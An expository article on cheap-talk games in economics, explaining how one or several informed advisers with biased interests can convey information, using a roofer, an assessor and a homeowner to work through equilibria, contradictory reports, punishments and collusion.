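# Cheap Talk with Several Senders and the Role of Contradictory Messages

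## One informed sender, and what a second one adds

In game theory, cheap talk means messages that cost nothing to send, are not binding, and cannot be verified by the listener. Much ordinary advice is cheap talk, such as a consultant's advice to a chief executive or a doctor's to a patient. Game theorists study how much information such messages can convey when the adviser and the listener want different things. The first models had one adviser. In later models, the listener has two or more advisers who know the same facts, so she can compare what they tell her. Much of that work depends on how she responds when their statements contradict each other.

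Crawford (2010), in *Gray Eminence?*, recalls that when he and Joel Sobel began studying cheap talk, most economists assumed that it could not be credible. They had learned to look for credibility in the cost of a signal from Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which able applicants prove themselves through an education that weaker ones would find too costly. The assumption is right for games of pure conflict, where any message that helped the listener would hurt the speaker, who would stop sending it. But Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) had made clear that talk can work very well between people who only need to coordinate. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the games between pure conflict and pure coordination.

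### The players and what they want

Suppose a homeowner has a leaking roof and cannot climb up to look at it. A roofer can, and he learns what share of the roof needs replacing. She wants to replace exactly that share, because replacing less would let the rain in and replacing more would waste money. She pays him by the square metre, so he would like to replace somewhat more, but not the whole roof, because he has another job starting on Monday. He tells her something about the damage, and then she decides how much work to order.

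The damaged share is the *state*, the fact that determines which action is best. The roofer is the *sender*, the informed adviser, and the homeowner is the *receiver*, the uninformed party who acts. The *bias* is the gap between the actions the sender and the receiver want in the same state. The homeowner doesn't know the state, but she knows the size of the bias, just as one may know that an economist always favours slightly lower interest rates than the central bank does. The roofer and the homeowner both want more work when the damage is worse, and they disagree only about how much more.

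Most of the literature uses one standard case for calculations, the *uniform-quadratic example*. The state θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each player's loss is the squared distance between the receiver's action y and that player's ideal action, so the receiver loses (y − θ)² and a sender with bias b loses (y − θ − b)². The receiver's best action is therefore the average value of θ given her beliefs.

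The usual solution concept is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which everyone's strategy is optimal at every point given their beliefs, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule does not apply to a message that the sender never sends in equilibrium, because the receiver would have to condition on an event of probability zero. Her belief after such a message is called an *off-path belief*, and the equilibrium concept leaves it open. But because she cannot commit in advance to a rule for answering messages, her action must still be optimal for her under some belief about the state. She could order half the roof or none of it, but not twice the roof, since no belief would make that optimal.

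*Babbling* is an equilibrium in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. The roofer says "it's bad" whatever he has seen, she replaces half the roof whatever he says, and neither has a reason to change. Cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium. The opposite extreme is *full revelation*, an equilibrium in which the receiver always learns the exact state.

### Why advice from one sender comes in intervals

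Full revelation is impossible with one biased sender. Suppose the roofer's bias is 1/12, half the roof is damaged, and the homeowner takes his figure at face value. He would report 7/12 and get exactly the job he wants. Discounting his figure would not help her. Farrell and Rabin (1996) make this point in *Cheap Talk* with a job applicant, Sally, who wants her employer to think her a little abler than she is, but not so able that she gets a job she cannot handle. If the employer discounts her claims by a fixed amount, she adds that amount to them.

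The employer may still learn something from her because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, her words can be informative without being precise. If the employer only ever draws one of a few conclusions about her ability, the smallest exaggeration open to her may be too large to be worth making.

Equilibria in the one-sender model all have this coarse form. A sender who prefers a high action to a low one in some state also prefers it in every higher state, so the states in which he steers the receiver to a given action lie side by side. In effect he divides the range of states into intervals and tells her which one contains the truth. Crawford's gloss on such a message is "I like what you do when I say this". (The original existence proof contained errors. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, supply a counterexample to some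 of its statements and a correct proof; the theorem stands.)

Where the intervals meet follows from one condition. Suppose there are two of them, with a break point t, and the sender says "low" below t and "high" above it. On hearing "low" the receiver knows that the state lies between 0 and t and takes the midpoint, t/2. On hearing "high" she takes (t + 1)/2. Just below t the sender must prefer the first action and just above t the second, so at t itself he must be indifferent. His ideal action there is t + b, and because his loss is symmetric around it, indifference puts t + b exactly halfway between the two actions:

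t + b = ½ · [t/2 + (t + 1)/2], which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

An unbiased sender would split the range in the middle. A sender who wants more work must have a lower break point, so that "low" covers a short interval and "high" a long one. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that if the break stayed at 1/2, a sender who saw a state of 1/2 would always say "high". Lengthening the upper interval moves its midpoint further from the break, until the action that follows "high" is more than even the sender at the break wants.

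With more intervals, the same condition must hold at every break, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. The i-th break of N intervals is then at i/N + 2bi(i − N), as *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) records. Because the growing intervals must fit in a fixed range, an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)). Two intervals need a bias below 1/4, three a bias below 1/12, and four a bias below 1/24. At 1/4 or above, the only equilibrium is babbling. A bias of 0.01 allows at most seven intervals.

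### A bias of one twelfth

If the roofer's bias is exactly 1/12, three intervals are barely ruled out, because the first would have length zero. The best the two can do is a single break at 1/2 − 2/12 = 1/3. The homeowner replaces 1/6 of the roof when the roofer says "low" and 2/3 when he says "high". A roofer who has found exactly a third of the roof damaged would like to replace 5/12, which is 1/4 away from either action, so he is indifferent between the two messages, as equilibrium requires.

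The receiver's expected squared error inside an interval is the interval's squared length divided by 12. This is 1/108 for the short interval and 1/27 for the long one, and weighting these by 1/3 and 2/3 gives an expected loss of 1/36, about 0.028. Under babbling her expected loss would be 1/12, about 0.083, so the biased sender's honest but vague message removes two thirds of it.

The sender's expected loss is tied to hers. Write e for the receiver's error, y − θ. The sender loses (e − b)², which expands to e² − 2be + b². In equilibrium her action is the average of the states consistent with the message, so her errors average out to zero and the middle term drops. What remains is

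sender's expected loss = receiver's expected loss + b².

The sender's expected loss includes the squared bias, b², in every equilibrium, because he can never raise the receiver's action on average. He can only affect the variance of her errors, which he dislikes as much as she does. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) shows the same relation for babbling, where the receiver loses 1/12 and the sender loses 1/12 + b². At a bias of 1/12, the possible outcomes compare as follows.

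| Outcome | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 12/144 | 13/144 |
| Two intervals | 4/144 | 5/144 |
| Full revelation | 0 | 1/144 |

Before he climbs the ladder, the roofer would gladly sign an enforceable promise to report the exact damage, since it would cut his own expected loss from 5/144 to 1/144. Crawford concludes that in the general model, too, both sides would gain in advance if the sender could commit to the truth. Once the roofer has seen the roof, however, he would rather exaggerate, and both are worse off because she knows this and distrusts him. She would even do better to let him decide than to rely on his report, since her expected loss would then be 1/144 and his would be zero. Lu (2017) notes in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* that several economists have studied that choice with one sender.

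These figures assume that the pair play the best available equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that the equilibrium with the most intervals gives both sides their highest expected payoff, calculated before the sender learns the state. This is a reason to expect that equilibrium, but not a proof that it will occur. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd for people who share a language to babble when they have no motive to mislead each other, but they also reject the rule that people will communicate as much as their incentives permit.

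Crawford cites experiments, including a 2006 one by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang, in which senders told the truth more often, and receivers believed them more readily, than any equilibrium allows. The results strongly supported the prediction that senders convey more information when their interests are closer to the receivers'. The loss of 1/36 is thus more useful as a benchmark than as a forecast of a particular homeowner's loss.

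### A second sender who knows the same state

*Cheap Talk* (Krishna and Morgan, 2018), an entry in a dictionary of economics, lists advice from additional experts among the remedies for a single expert's vagueness, along with longer conversations and contracts. Suppose the homeowner sends a second person up the ladder. If he is another roofer, he also wants more work done than she does, and the two experts have *like biases*, meaning that both want to move the action in the same direction. If he is an assessor from her insurance company, he wants less work done than she does, and the two experts have *opposing biases*.

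She still cannot check either statement against the roof, but she can compare the two. A *contradiction* is a pair of messages that could not occur if both senders were following their equilibrium strategies. Messages can differ without contradicting each other. Suppose the first man says only whether the damage is above or below a third, and the second says only whether it is above or below two thirds. "Above a third" and "below two thirds" are compatible, and together they tell her more than either man did alone. "Below a third" and "above two thirds" cannot both be true, so if she hears that pair, she knows that at least one of them has departed from his strategy.

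With one sender, surprises of this sort hardly matter. If he uses a word that he was never supposed to use, the receiver can treat it as one of the words she expected. He gains nothing, because the expected word is also free and would have led to the same action. The MIT lecture contrasts this with Spence's job market, where this approach fails because nobody would have a reason to pay for a degree if employers treated applicants without one as if they had it. In cheap talk, the sender can even use every available message some of the time without changing the outcome, so that no message comes as a surprise. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025), citing work by Farrell, explains that rules about which off-path beliefs are reasonable therefore cannot eliminate any outcome of a one-sender game.

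An odd reading of unexpected words can still make a one-sender equilibrium hard to believe in, even where no formal rule about off-path beliefs excludes it. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two jobs needs doing, and she would most like to be hired as a well-paid manager without saying which. In one equilibrium she reveals it anyway, but only because the employer interprets every possible utterance, including "I refuse to tell you", as naming one job or the other. Farrell and Rabin call this interpretation weird, though logically consistent.

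Lai, Lim and Wang (2014) point out in *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that, with two senders, inconsistent messages give rise to off-path beliefs that the receiver can no longer set aside. Each message may be familiar on its own, but the combination should not have occurred. The receiver could still treat the pair as one she expected by supposing that one sender had said what the other did, but she then has to choose which sender to correct, and her choice determines who gains from lying.

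Suppose that half the roof is damaged, that both men are roofers with a bias of 1/12, and that she expects each to report the exact share. If both do, she replaces half, and each of them loses 1/144. Suppose instead that the first roofer says 7/12 while the second says 1/2. If she believes the first, he gets his ideal action and loses nothing, so honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium. If she always believes the second, the first gains nothing by exaggerating, but the second becomes a single trusted adviser and will exaggerate himself. She could also respond to the disagreement by replacing nothing. The first roofer would then lose (7/12)², or 49/144, which is more than the 1/144 he would have lost by telling the truth.

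The refusal is a *punishment action*, the action the receiver takes after a contradiction, chosen so that no sender gains by causing one. Because she cannot commit in advance, the refusal must be optimal for her under some belief, here that the roof is sound. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium permits this belief, since Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs after a contradiction. But it is doubtful that anyone would hold it after hearing two experts put the damage at half the roof or more. Lu describes both sides of the dispute. Krishna and Morgan observed that if biases are small enough relative to the range of states, the threat of an action that nobody likes can sustain full revelation. Marco Battaglini replied that such threats depend on implausible beliefs. If the senders observed the state with slight errors, their reports would often differ a little even when both were honest, and the receiver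 would be mistaken to respond drastically.

When two reports contradict each other, the homeowner knows that someone deviated but usually not who. A third informed sender could settle it. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) studies a model in which reporting has costs and shows that, with three or more senders, the receiver can adopt whatever the others agree on when a single sender deviates. This leads to full revelation whatever the direction of the biases. With two senders there is no majority, so a punishment has to deter both of them at once, which can be difficult when their biases oppose. Suppose the second sender is the assessor, with a bias of −1/12, and a twelfth of the roof is damaged. His ideal is no repair. If the homeowner orders no work whenever the reports differ, he gets his ideal outcome by making sure they do.

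Arrangements with two senders differ in who speaks first, in what each sender knows and wants, and in which actions the receiver may take. For each arrangement, the questions are what the receiver can conclude from a contradiction, whether she has a credible response that hurts the sender who caused it even when she cannot tell which one did, and who gains from the extra advice. In the uniform-quadratic example, as long as messages do not directly affect payoffs and the receiver can choose any action, each sender's expected loss is still hers plus his own squared bias. Anything that makes her better informed on average therefore lowers the expected losses of all three, calculated before anyone has seen the state. If lying directly reduces a sender's payoff, or if the receiver may choose only among certain policies, that relation can fail, and a sender may then lose when she is better informed.

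## Two senders who report at the same time

Suppose the homeowner sends two experts to inspect the roof. Both see the true damaged share, θ, which lies between 0 and 1. She asks each to write that share on a slip of paper without seeing the other's slip, so neither can adjust his figure to the other's, as the second could if they spoke in turn. She then reads their reports, m₁ and m₂, and decides how much of the roof to replace.

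She wants to be able to work out the exact share from the slips every time. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, explain that she need only consider equilibria in which both experts write down the truth. If the experts could reveal the state in equilibrium using another code, there would also be a truthful equilibrium with the same outcomes.

When the slips agree, she believes the figure. When they differ, her response must be one that neither expert would want to bring about by lying while the other is honest. She can choose any action from 0 to 1, since each is optimal for her under some belief about the damage.

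### Two roofers

If both experts are roofers, with biases b₁ and b₂ above zero, she can act on the lower of the two reports. Suppose the damage is θ and one roofer reports it truthfully. If the other reports a higher figure, the honest report is the lower one and she still replaces θ. If he reports a lower figure, he gets a job smaller than θ, which is further from his ideal of θ + b than θ itself. Neither roofer can therefore gain by lying when the other is truthful, so both can report honestly and she learns θ in every state.

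This proof holds for biases of any size. Although a single roofer with a bias of 1/4 or more can tell her nothing, two such roofers can reveal the roof's exact condition, even if each would like the whole roof replaced regardless.

Her response to a contradiction is also plausible. Suppose the slips read 7/12 and 1/2. If only one man has lied, either the damage is 1/2 and he overstated it, or it is 7/12 and he understated it. Neither roofer has any interest in understating damage, so she has good reason to believe the lower figure.

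The roofers' incentive to be honest is weak, however. If one inflates his figure and his colleague is honest, the colleague's report limits the job, so the inflated figure does no harm. If his colleague has inflated his figure too, it helps. Suppose half the roof is damaged and both have a bias of 1/12. Both may then report 7/12, in which case she replaces 7/12 of the roof and each gets exactly what he wants. Reporting one's own ideal weakly dominates reporting the truth, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better.

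She could give each roofer a strict reason to be honest by ordering no work whenever the slips differ. Ambrus and Takahashi use this kind of punishment in one of their proofs for similar biases. But the threat depends on a less plausible belief, and the two men could still agree on an inflated figure.

### A roofer and an assessor

Acting on the lower report fails if one of the experts is the insurance company's assessor, who wants less work done than she does. He would understate the damage, and she would follow him. Acting on the higher report fails if one of them is the roofer, who would overstate the damage.

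Call the roofer sender 1, with bias b₁ above zero, and the assessor sender 2, with bias b₂ below zero. Suppose their reports differ and only one of them has lied. If the assessor's figure m₂ is true, the roofer's ideal action is m₂ + b₁. Honesty would have given him m₂, which is b₁ away from his ideal, so he gains from his lie if her action is closer than that. This is the case anywhere strictly between m₂ and m₂ + 2b₁. If instead the roofer's figure m₁ is true, the assessor's ideal is m₁ − |b₂|, and he gains from any action strictly between m₁ − 2|b₂| and m₁. She does not know which man lied, so her action y must avoid both ranges:

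y outside (m₂, m₂ + 2b₁) and y outside (m₁ − 2|b₂|, m₁).

Full revelation is possible if she can find such an action between 0 and 1 for every pair of differing reports. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, worked out this test for a state on a line. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, had found that a legislature free to choose any policy can achieve full efficiency with advisers whose interests conflict.

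Let the biases be 1/12 and −1/12, so that each range is 1/6 wide, and suppose the roofer writes 0.6 and the assessor 0.5. If the roofer lied, he gains from any action between 0.5 and 0.667. If the assessor lied, he gains from any action between 0.433 and 0.6. To avoid rewarding a lie, she must replace at most 0.433 of the roof or at least 0.667, which means going below both reports or above both. Accepting 0.6 would reward the roofer if he had lied, accepting 0.5 would reward the assessor if he had lied, and choosing the midpoint would reward whichever of them had lied.

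If the two men swap figures, the roofer writes 0.5 and the assessor writes 0.6. The roofer would have gained only from an action between 0.6 and 0.767, and the assessor only from one between 0.333 and 0.5, so any action from 0.5 to 0.6 rewards neither. Such a compromise is possible because the roofer, who wants more work, has given the lower figure and the assessor, who wants less, has given the higher one.

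When the roofer's figure is the higher one, a wide disagreement is easier to handle than a narrow one. If he writes 0.7 and the assessor writes 0.5, she can believe the assessor. An assessor who had seen damage of 0.7 would have wanted to replace about 0.617 and would have preferred 0.7 to 0.5, so he would have had no reason to write 0.5.

### How large the biases can be

If the roofer's report is the lower one, she always has a safe action, because everything between the two reports will do. The difficult case is m₁ > m₂. She can then choose an action low enough to deter both men, namely the smaller of m₂ and m₁ − 2|b₂|. This action exists unless it falls below zero, which happens when m₁ is less than 2|b₂|. Or she can choose a high one, the larger of m₁ and m₂ + 2b₁, which exists unless m₂ is greater than 1 − 2b₁. She therefore has neither option when

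1 − 2b₁ < m₂ < m₁ < 2|b₂|.

No action between the two reports can help her in that case. The range that tempts the roofer runs from m₂ past the top of the scale, the range that tempts the assessor runs from m₁ past the bottom, and they overlap in the middle. Reports that satisfy the inequality exist exactly when 1 − 2b₁ is less than 2|b₂|. So with opposing biases, full revelation is possible if and only if

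|b₁| + |b₂| ≤ 1/2.

Biases of 1/12 and −1/12 easily meet the condition because their absolute values add up to 1/6, but biases of 0.3 and −0.3 don't, because theirs add up to 0.6. If the roofer then writes 0.55 and the assessor 0.45, the roofer would gain from any action above 0.45 and the assessor from any action below 0.55, so any action she takes rewards at least one of them.

The condition depends on the limits on the damage, which can be anything from none to the whole roof, and not on how likely each state is. If the state had no upper or lower limit, she could always find an action extreme enough to deter both men. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full revelation is possible whenever the biases add up to no more than half the greatest distance between two states. They apply the same test to decisions with several parts, using balls in place of the ranges.

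They also show that when full revelation is impossible, there are two regions of states such that, in every equilibrium, her action misses the truth by more than some fixed amount throughout at least one of them. Her expected loss can still be small. With biases of 0.3 and −0.3, the only contradictions that leave her without a safe response are those in which both reports lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose both experts write "about half" when the damage is in that range and the exact share otherwise, and she replaces half the roof when both write "about half". She now has a safe response to every contradiction. For instance, if the roofer writes 0.7 and the assessor writes "about half", she replaces a tenth of the roof. Her expected loss is 0.2³/12, or about 0.0007, compared with 0.083 under babbling.

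The limit of 1/2 also depends on each expert sending one definite message in each state. Ambrus and Takahashi point out that full revelation may become possible beyond the limit if the senders randomize, because a liar then faces an uncertain punishment and the senders dislike risk. For example, each expert could privately toss a coin and write the result beside the figure on his slip. She ignores the coins if the figures agree. If the figures differ, she replaces nothing when the coins match and the whole roof when they do not. A liar cannot influence the odds, and an even chance of 0 or 1 gives him an expected loss of at least 1/4, whatever his ideal action. Honesty gives him a loss of b², which is at most 1/4 as long as his bias is at most 1/2. The experts with biases of 0.3 and −0.3 would then tell her the exact share.

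This agrees with a condition for learning whatever two experts both know. *Decision rules revealing commonly known events* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2013) shows that each expert's bias must be smaller than the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the available actions. For actions between 0 and 1 that radius is 1/2, so each bias must be below 1/2, regardless of their sum.

The coin toss also means she need not look at the figures once she sees that they differ. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, in *Decision Rules for Experts with Opposing Interests*, prove that under the best rules for consulting two experts, the punishment for a contradiction does not depend on the reports. A single certain action could not deter both experts from disagreeing here. If she replaced a fixed share c after every disagreement, the roofer would disagree whenever the damage was slightly below c. If c were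 zero, the assessor would disagree whenever the damage was slight.

### What the experts get, and what they may do instead

In a fully revealing equilibrium the homeowner never carries out her threats. Her loss is zero, and each expert loses only his squared bias, which is his smallest expected loss in any equilibrium of the uniform-quadratic example. If the experts had to choose an equilibrium before climbing the ladder, both would therefore choose full revelation over any less informative one.

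But babbling is still an equilibrium, as it always is in cheap talk. She could also listen only to the roofer, which would bring back the equilibrium with two intervals. So the condition on the biases determines whether she can learn the exact share, but doesn't guarantee that she will.

### Small disagreements and large responses

The example with biases of 1/12 and −1/12 shows how serious Battaglini's objection to implausible beliefs is. If the roofer writes 0.501 and the assessor 0.5, she must avoid the range from about 0.334 to 0.667, so she has to move about a sixth of the roof away from both figures because they differ by a thousandth. To justify this, she must believe that the damage is around a third or around two thirds, when both experts have put it at about half. If she believed the obvious explanation, that somebody measured slightly wrong, she would replace half.

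A cleverer choice of punishment cannot avoid the jump either. When two reports nearly coincide and the roofer's is slightly higher, the nearest safe action is about twice the smaller bias away. Ambrus and Takahashi formalize the objection as a requirement they call diagonal continuity. As the two reported states get closer, the receiver's action must approach the one she would take if the senders agreed. If one sender is biased upward and the other downward, no fully revealing equilibrium meets this requirement, however small the biases. The two roofers' equilibrium does meet it, because the receiver acts on the lower report, so the objection doesn't apply there.

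Lu's *Monotonic Cheap Talk* (2018) imposes a stronger requirement, that the receiver's action must strictly rise whenever one sender's report rises and the other's does not fall. Lu reasons that a receiver who gets an unexpected pair of messages may wonder whether she has misread a high message as low or a low one as high, and will settle on an action in between. This requirement rules out full revelation even with two roofers, because if one of them wrote slightly more than the truth, the job would grow slightly and he would gain.

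In the remaining equilibria, the messages divide the states into intervals, as they do with one sender. Only one sender changes his message at each break between intervals, and he must be indifferent between his two messages there. The sender who wants higher actions changes his message at the breaks among the low states, and the sender who wants lower actions does so among the high states. So the roofer is informative about light damage and the assessor about heavy damage.

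With biases of 1/12 and −1/12, the best equilibrium of this kind has three intervals. For each sender to be indifferent at their own break, the interval above the roofer's break must be 1/3 longer than the one below it, and the interval above the assessor's break must be 1/3 shorter than the one below it, so the lengths are 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9. The roofer says whether the damage is above or below 2/9, and the assessor says whether it is above or below 7/9. The homeowner only has to count how many said "above", and she replaces 1/9 of the roof if neither did, half if one did, and 8/9 if both did.

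If the roofer said "below 2/9" and the assessor said "above 7/9", at least one of them would be lying, and she would count one "above" and replace half the roof. This moderate response keeps both men honest, because the assessor does not want to raise the job from 1/9 to half when the damage is light, and the roofer does not want to cut it from 8/9 to half when the damage is heavy.

| Outcome with biases of 1/12 and −1/12 | Homeowner's expected loss | Each expert's expected loss |
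|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| Only the roofer informative, two intervals | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| Both informative, three intervals | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| Full revelation | 0 | 0.007 |

The second expert thus removes about two fifths of the loss that remains when the roofer is the only expert, without any drastic threats. Removing the rest with these two experts requires responses of the kind Battaglini found implausible. Researchers disagree about how much of his objection holds when senders observe the state with error. Lu cites later work in which equilibria close to full revelation survive the type of error Battaglini considered, provided the range of states is large or there are many senders.

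### A third expert and the risk of collusion

If three experts have seen the roof, the homeowner can act on whatever figure at least two of them report. A lone liar then cannot change her action, whatever his preferences, because the two honest reports match. If all three figures differ, at least two experts must have lied. No single liar can produce that situation, so her response to it does not matter for the equilibrium.

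The belief behind this rule is far more natural than the ones she needs with a roofer and an assessor. When two experts report 1/2 and one reports 7/12, a single lie explains the reports if the damage is 1/2, but it would take two matching lies if the damage is 7/12. Small discrepancies also cause no jump, as long as two of the reports still match exactly. But an expert whose report cannot change anything has no reason to be honest except that lying gains him nothing.

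Two experts who coordinate can defeat the rule. Suppose half the roof is damaged, and the experts are the assessor and two roofers, each with a bias of 1/12. If the roofers agree to write 7/12, she follows them and concludes that the honest assessor is lying. Each roofer reduces his loss from 1/144 to zero. Neither is tempted to break the agreement, because a roofer who wrote 1/2 instead would match the assessor and get a smaller job.

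She can guard against this by treating the two roofers as a single sender. If they agree with each other but not with the assessor, either they have lied together or he has lied alone, so she faces the two-sender problem again. The absolute biases of a roofer and the assessor must still add up to no more than 1/2, and she must still respond drastically to a narrow disagreement. If one roofer agrees with the assessor and the other doesn't, she can safely believe the two who agree, because a roofer and an assessor never both gain from the same lie.

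If all three experts are roofers, she has no such protection. When half the roof is damaged, they can all write 7/12, and their slips look exactly like three honest reports of a roof with 7/12 damaged. Because the slips don't contradict each other, even an enforceable promise about how she will treat disagreements would not help.

*Eliciting information from a committee* (Zapechelnyuk, 2013) studies experts who collude in what they disclose to a listener who can commit to a rule in advance, as in mechanism design. Under fairly general conditions, full disclosure is possible if and only if its outcome is Pareto undominated for the committee, meaning that no other outcome would make some members better off and none worse off. A committee of three roofers fails this condition because they would all prefer a somewhat larger job than the damage calls for. A committee with a roofer and an assessor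 meets it because any change from the true figure hurts one of the two.

The same test reverses the ranking of pairs. With two roofers, the homeowner can deter either from lying alone by acting on the lower report, whatever their biases, but she cannot stop them from inflating their figures together. A roofer and an assessor have no lie that both would want to tell, so they would not collude, but each is harder to deter from lying alone. Lu's equilibrium with three intervals deters both kinds of lying. Lu calls an equilibrium collusion-proof if no group of senders, of any size, can change their messages so that all of them gain while the receiver's strategy stays fixed. The homeowner who counts how many experts said "above" has that protection and accepts an expected loss of 0.016 in return.

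## Two senders who speak in turn

Suppose the homeowner, instead of collecting slips of paper, has the experts announce their figures aloud in turn, so that the second hears the first one's figure before giving his own. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies this arrangement, again assuming that both experts know the exact damage. A similar situation arises when a doctor gives a second opinion after seeing the first doctor's diagnosis.

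When the experts couldn't see each other's messages, honesty only had to be each one's best choice if the other was honest. Now the second expert can react to a lie by the first. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the second expert's reply must be the best one for him after any message the first might send.

### Why the lower report no longer works

With two roofers and simultaneous reports, the homeowner could learn the exact damage by acting on the lower figure. Suppose she keeps that rule when they report in turn, half the roof is damaged, and both roofers have a bias of 1/12, so each wants her to replace 0.583 of the roof. The first reports 0.55. If the second reports 0.5, she replaces half the roof, which is 0.083 less than he wants. If he repeats 0.55, the job is only 0.033 less than he wants, so he repeats it. The first roofer can foresee this, so he has an incentive to exaggerate.

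If the two men wrote their messages on slips of paper, each would have to trust the other to exaggerate too. When they speak in turn, the first can start exaggerating alone and leave his colleague to join in.

Krishna and Morgan prove that when two experts speak in turn, no perfect Bayesian equilibrium is fully revealing, whether the experts are biased in the same direction or in opposite directions.

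With two roofers, no rule can reveal every state. Suppose one did, and half the roof is damaged. The first roofer says what he would have said if the damage were 0.51. The second roofer can then bring about a job of 0.51 by going along with him. He cannot bring about any job between 0.51 and 0.677. If he could, he would also do so when the damage really was 0.51, because he would prefer such a job to the correct one, and the rule would fail in that state. So 0.51 is the closest he can get to his ideal of 0.583, and both roofers gain from the lie.

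With an assessor and a roofer, the difficulty arises only near one end of the scale. Suppose the assessor speaks first, has a bias of −1/12, and claims that 0.94 of the roof is damaged when the truth is 0.95. If 0.94 were true, the roofer would have to have no reason to object, so the rule cannot let him get anything between 0.94 and 1.107 by objecting. Since the whole roof is only 1, he cannot get anything above 0.94. The roofer therefore has no way to object, and the assessor's lie succeeds.

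The theorem assumes that nobody randomizes. The coin toss helped with large biases when the senders reported simultaneously, but it does not help here, because the last speaker would hear his colleague's result before announcing his own and could choose which punishment followed.

### Two roofers

In Krishna and Morgan's main example of like biases, one expert has a bias of 1/40 and the other has a bias of 1/9. I will call them the moderate roofer and the greedy roofer, and the moderate one speaks first.

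If the homeowner consulted only the moderate roofer, he could divide the range of damage into four intervals, with breaks at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Her expected loss would be 0.0083. The greedy roofer alone could give her only two intervals, with a break at 5/18, and her loss would be 0.0332. If neither man knew about the other, she could combine their answers and reduce her loss slightly, to 0.0081.

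That combination is no longer an equilibrium once the roofers know about each other. The greedy roofer's break at 5/18 shortens the interval above 0.1, so the job for that interval is closer to what the moderate roofer wants. When the damage is just below 0.1, he now prefers to claim that it is above 0.1.

In the best equilibrium where both men's advice matters, the breaks are at 1/72, 23/180 and 41/120, or about 0.01, 0.13 and 0.34. Everything above 0.34 falls into a single interval. Her expected loss is 0.0247, about three times her loss with the moderate roofer alone.

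The damage comes from the break at 0.34, which the greedy roofer marks. He is indifferent there only if the interval above the break is 4/9 longer than the one below it, which leaves little room for the other intervals.

More generally, if both roofers preferred the larger of the two neighbouring jobs at some break, the first speaker would claim that damage just below the break was above it, and his colleague would back him up. The less biased roofer must therefore be willing to accept the smaller job at every break. By the calculation for a single sender, each interval must then exceed the length of the one below it by at least four times his bias, or 0.1 if his bias is 1/40.

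With the moderate roofer alone, the difference is exactly 0.1 at every break, which is the most even division this condition allows. An even division keeps her expected loss low because the loss depends on the cubes of the interval lengths. Adding the greedy roofer can only make the intervals more unequal.

The greedy roofer can still discipline his moderate colleague. In another of Krishna and Morgan's equilibria for this pair, the first break is at 1/180. When the damage is slightly above that point, the moderate roofer would prefer a job of 1/360 to the intended 23/360. But if he proposed the smaller job, the greedy roofer would object and the result would be 83/360, which the moderate roofer likes least of the three. This threat keeps the moderate roofer from understating the damage, but the homeowner needs protection from exaggeration. Her expected loss in this equilibrium is 0.0250.

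The greedy roofer would also do better if the homeowner didn't consult him. His expected loss is the homeowner's plus his squared bias, so it is about 0.021 if she asks only the moderate roofer and 0.037 in the best equilibrium where both roofers influence her decision. Krishna and Morgan conclude that, before anyone sees the state, all three would agree that she should consult only the less biased expert.

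Two roofers with biases of 1/12 therefore leave her with a loss of 0.028, the same as one of them would, although they could have told her everything if they had reported simultaneously. The second expert makes no difference whether he is slightly more biased than the first or much more biased.

This result covers only *monotonic* equilibria, in which the receiver's action never falls as the state rises. Every equilibrium with one sender has this property, but Krishna and Morgan give an example of an equilibrium with two senders that lacks it. They also give conditions under which all equilibria with like biases are monotonic. Their conclusions about opposing biases hold without the restriction.

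### A roofer and an assessor

When the experts' biases are 1/12 and −1/12, the homeowner can still use the three-interval equilibrium from the simultaneous case, with breaks at 2/9 and 7/9. Hearing the roofer first gives the assessor no reason to change his answer, and the roofer cannot use the assessor's reply to get a better job. So her expected loss is still 0.016, compared with 0.028 with one expert.

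She can do much better by letting the assessor speak first and then checking whether the roofer's reply is *self-serving*. It is self-serving if, were the assessor's figure true, the roofer would gain from having her follow his figure instead of the assessor's. She follows the assessor if the reply is self-serving, and the roofer otherwise.

Miura (2012), in *Strategic Communication Games*, sets this test out formally. If the assessor says m₁, the roofer's ideal job would be m₁ + 1/12, and he would prefer anything strictly between m₁ and m₁ + 1/6 to the assessor's figure. A reply m₂ is therefore self-serving when

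m₁ < m₂ < m₁ + 2b₂,

where b₂ is the roofer's bias. Glynia (2022), in *Essays on Information Economics*, calls this range the roofer's "lying zone".

Suppose half the roof is damaged and the assessor says so. The roofer would like to replace 0.583 of it, but she would ignore that request as self-serving. The smallest increase she would accept is to 0.667, which is as far from his ideal as 0.5 is. He gains nothing by objecting, so he agrees.

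If the assessor says 0.45, the lying zone moves down with his figure and ends at 0.617. The roofer can then ask for 0.617, which is only 0.033 from the roofer's ideal, and she will believe him. The assessor wanted 0.417 replaced and would have got 0.5 by telling the truth, so the lie leaves him worse off. A bigger lie doesn't help the assessor either. If he says 0.4, the roofer can ask for exactly 0.583 and get it, which is still worse for the assessor than 0.5.

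If the assessor overstated the damage, he would only get a bigger job than if he reported it truthfully. So he reports the exact share, the roofer confirms it, and the homeowner learns the state.

The test works as long as the roofer has room to object, but if the assessor's figure is above 5/6, the lying zone extends past the whole roof. The homeowner then treats any such figure as meaning only "more than five sixths", ignores the roofer's answer, and replaces 11/12 of the roof, the middle of that range. Falsely giving a lower figure would give the roofer a chance to demand even more than 11/12.

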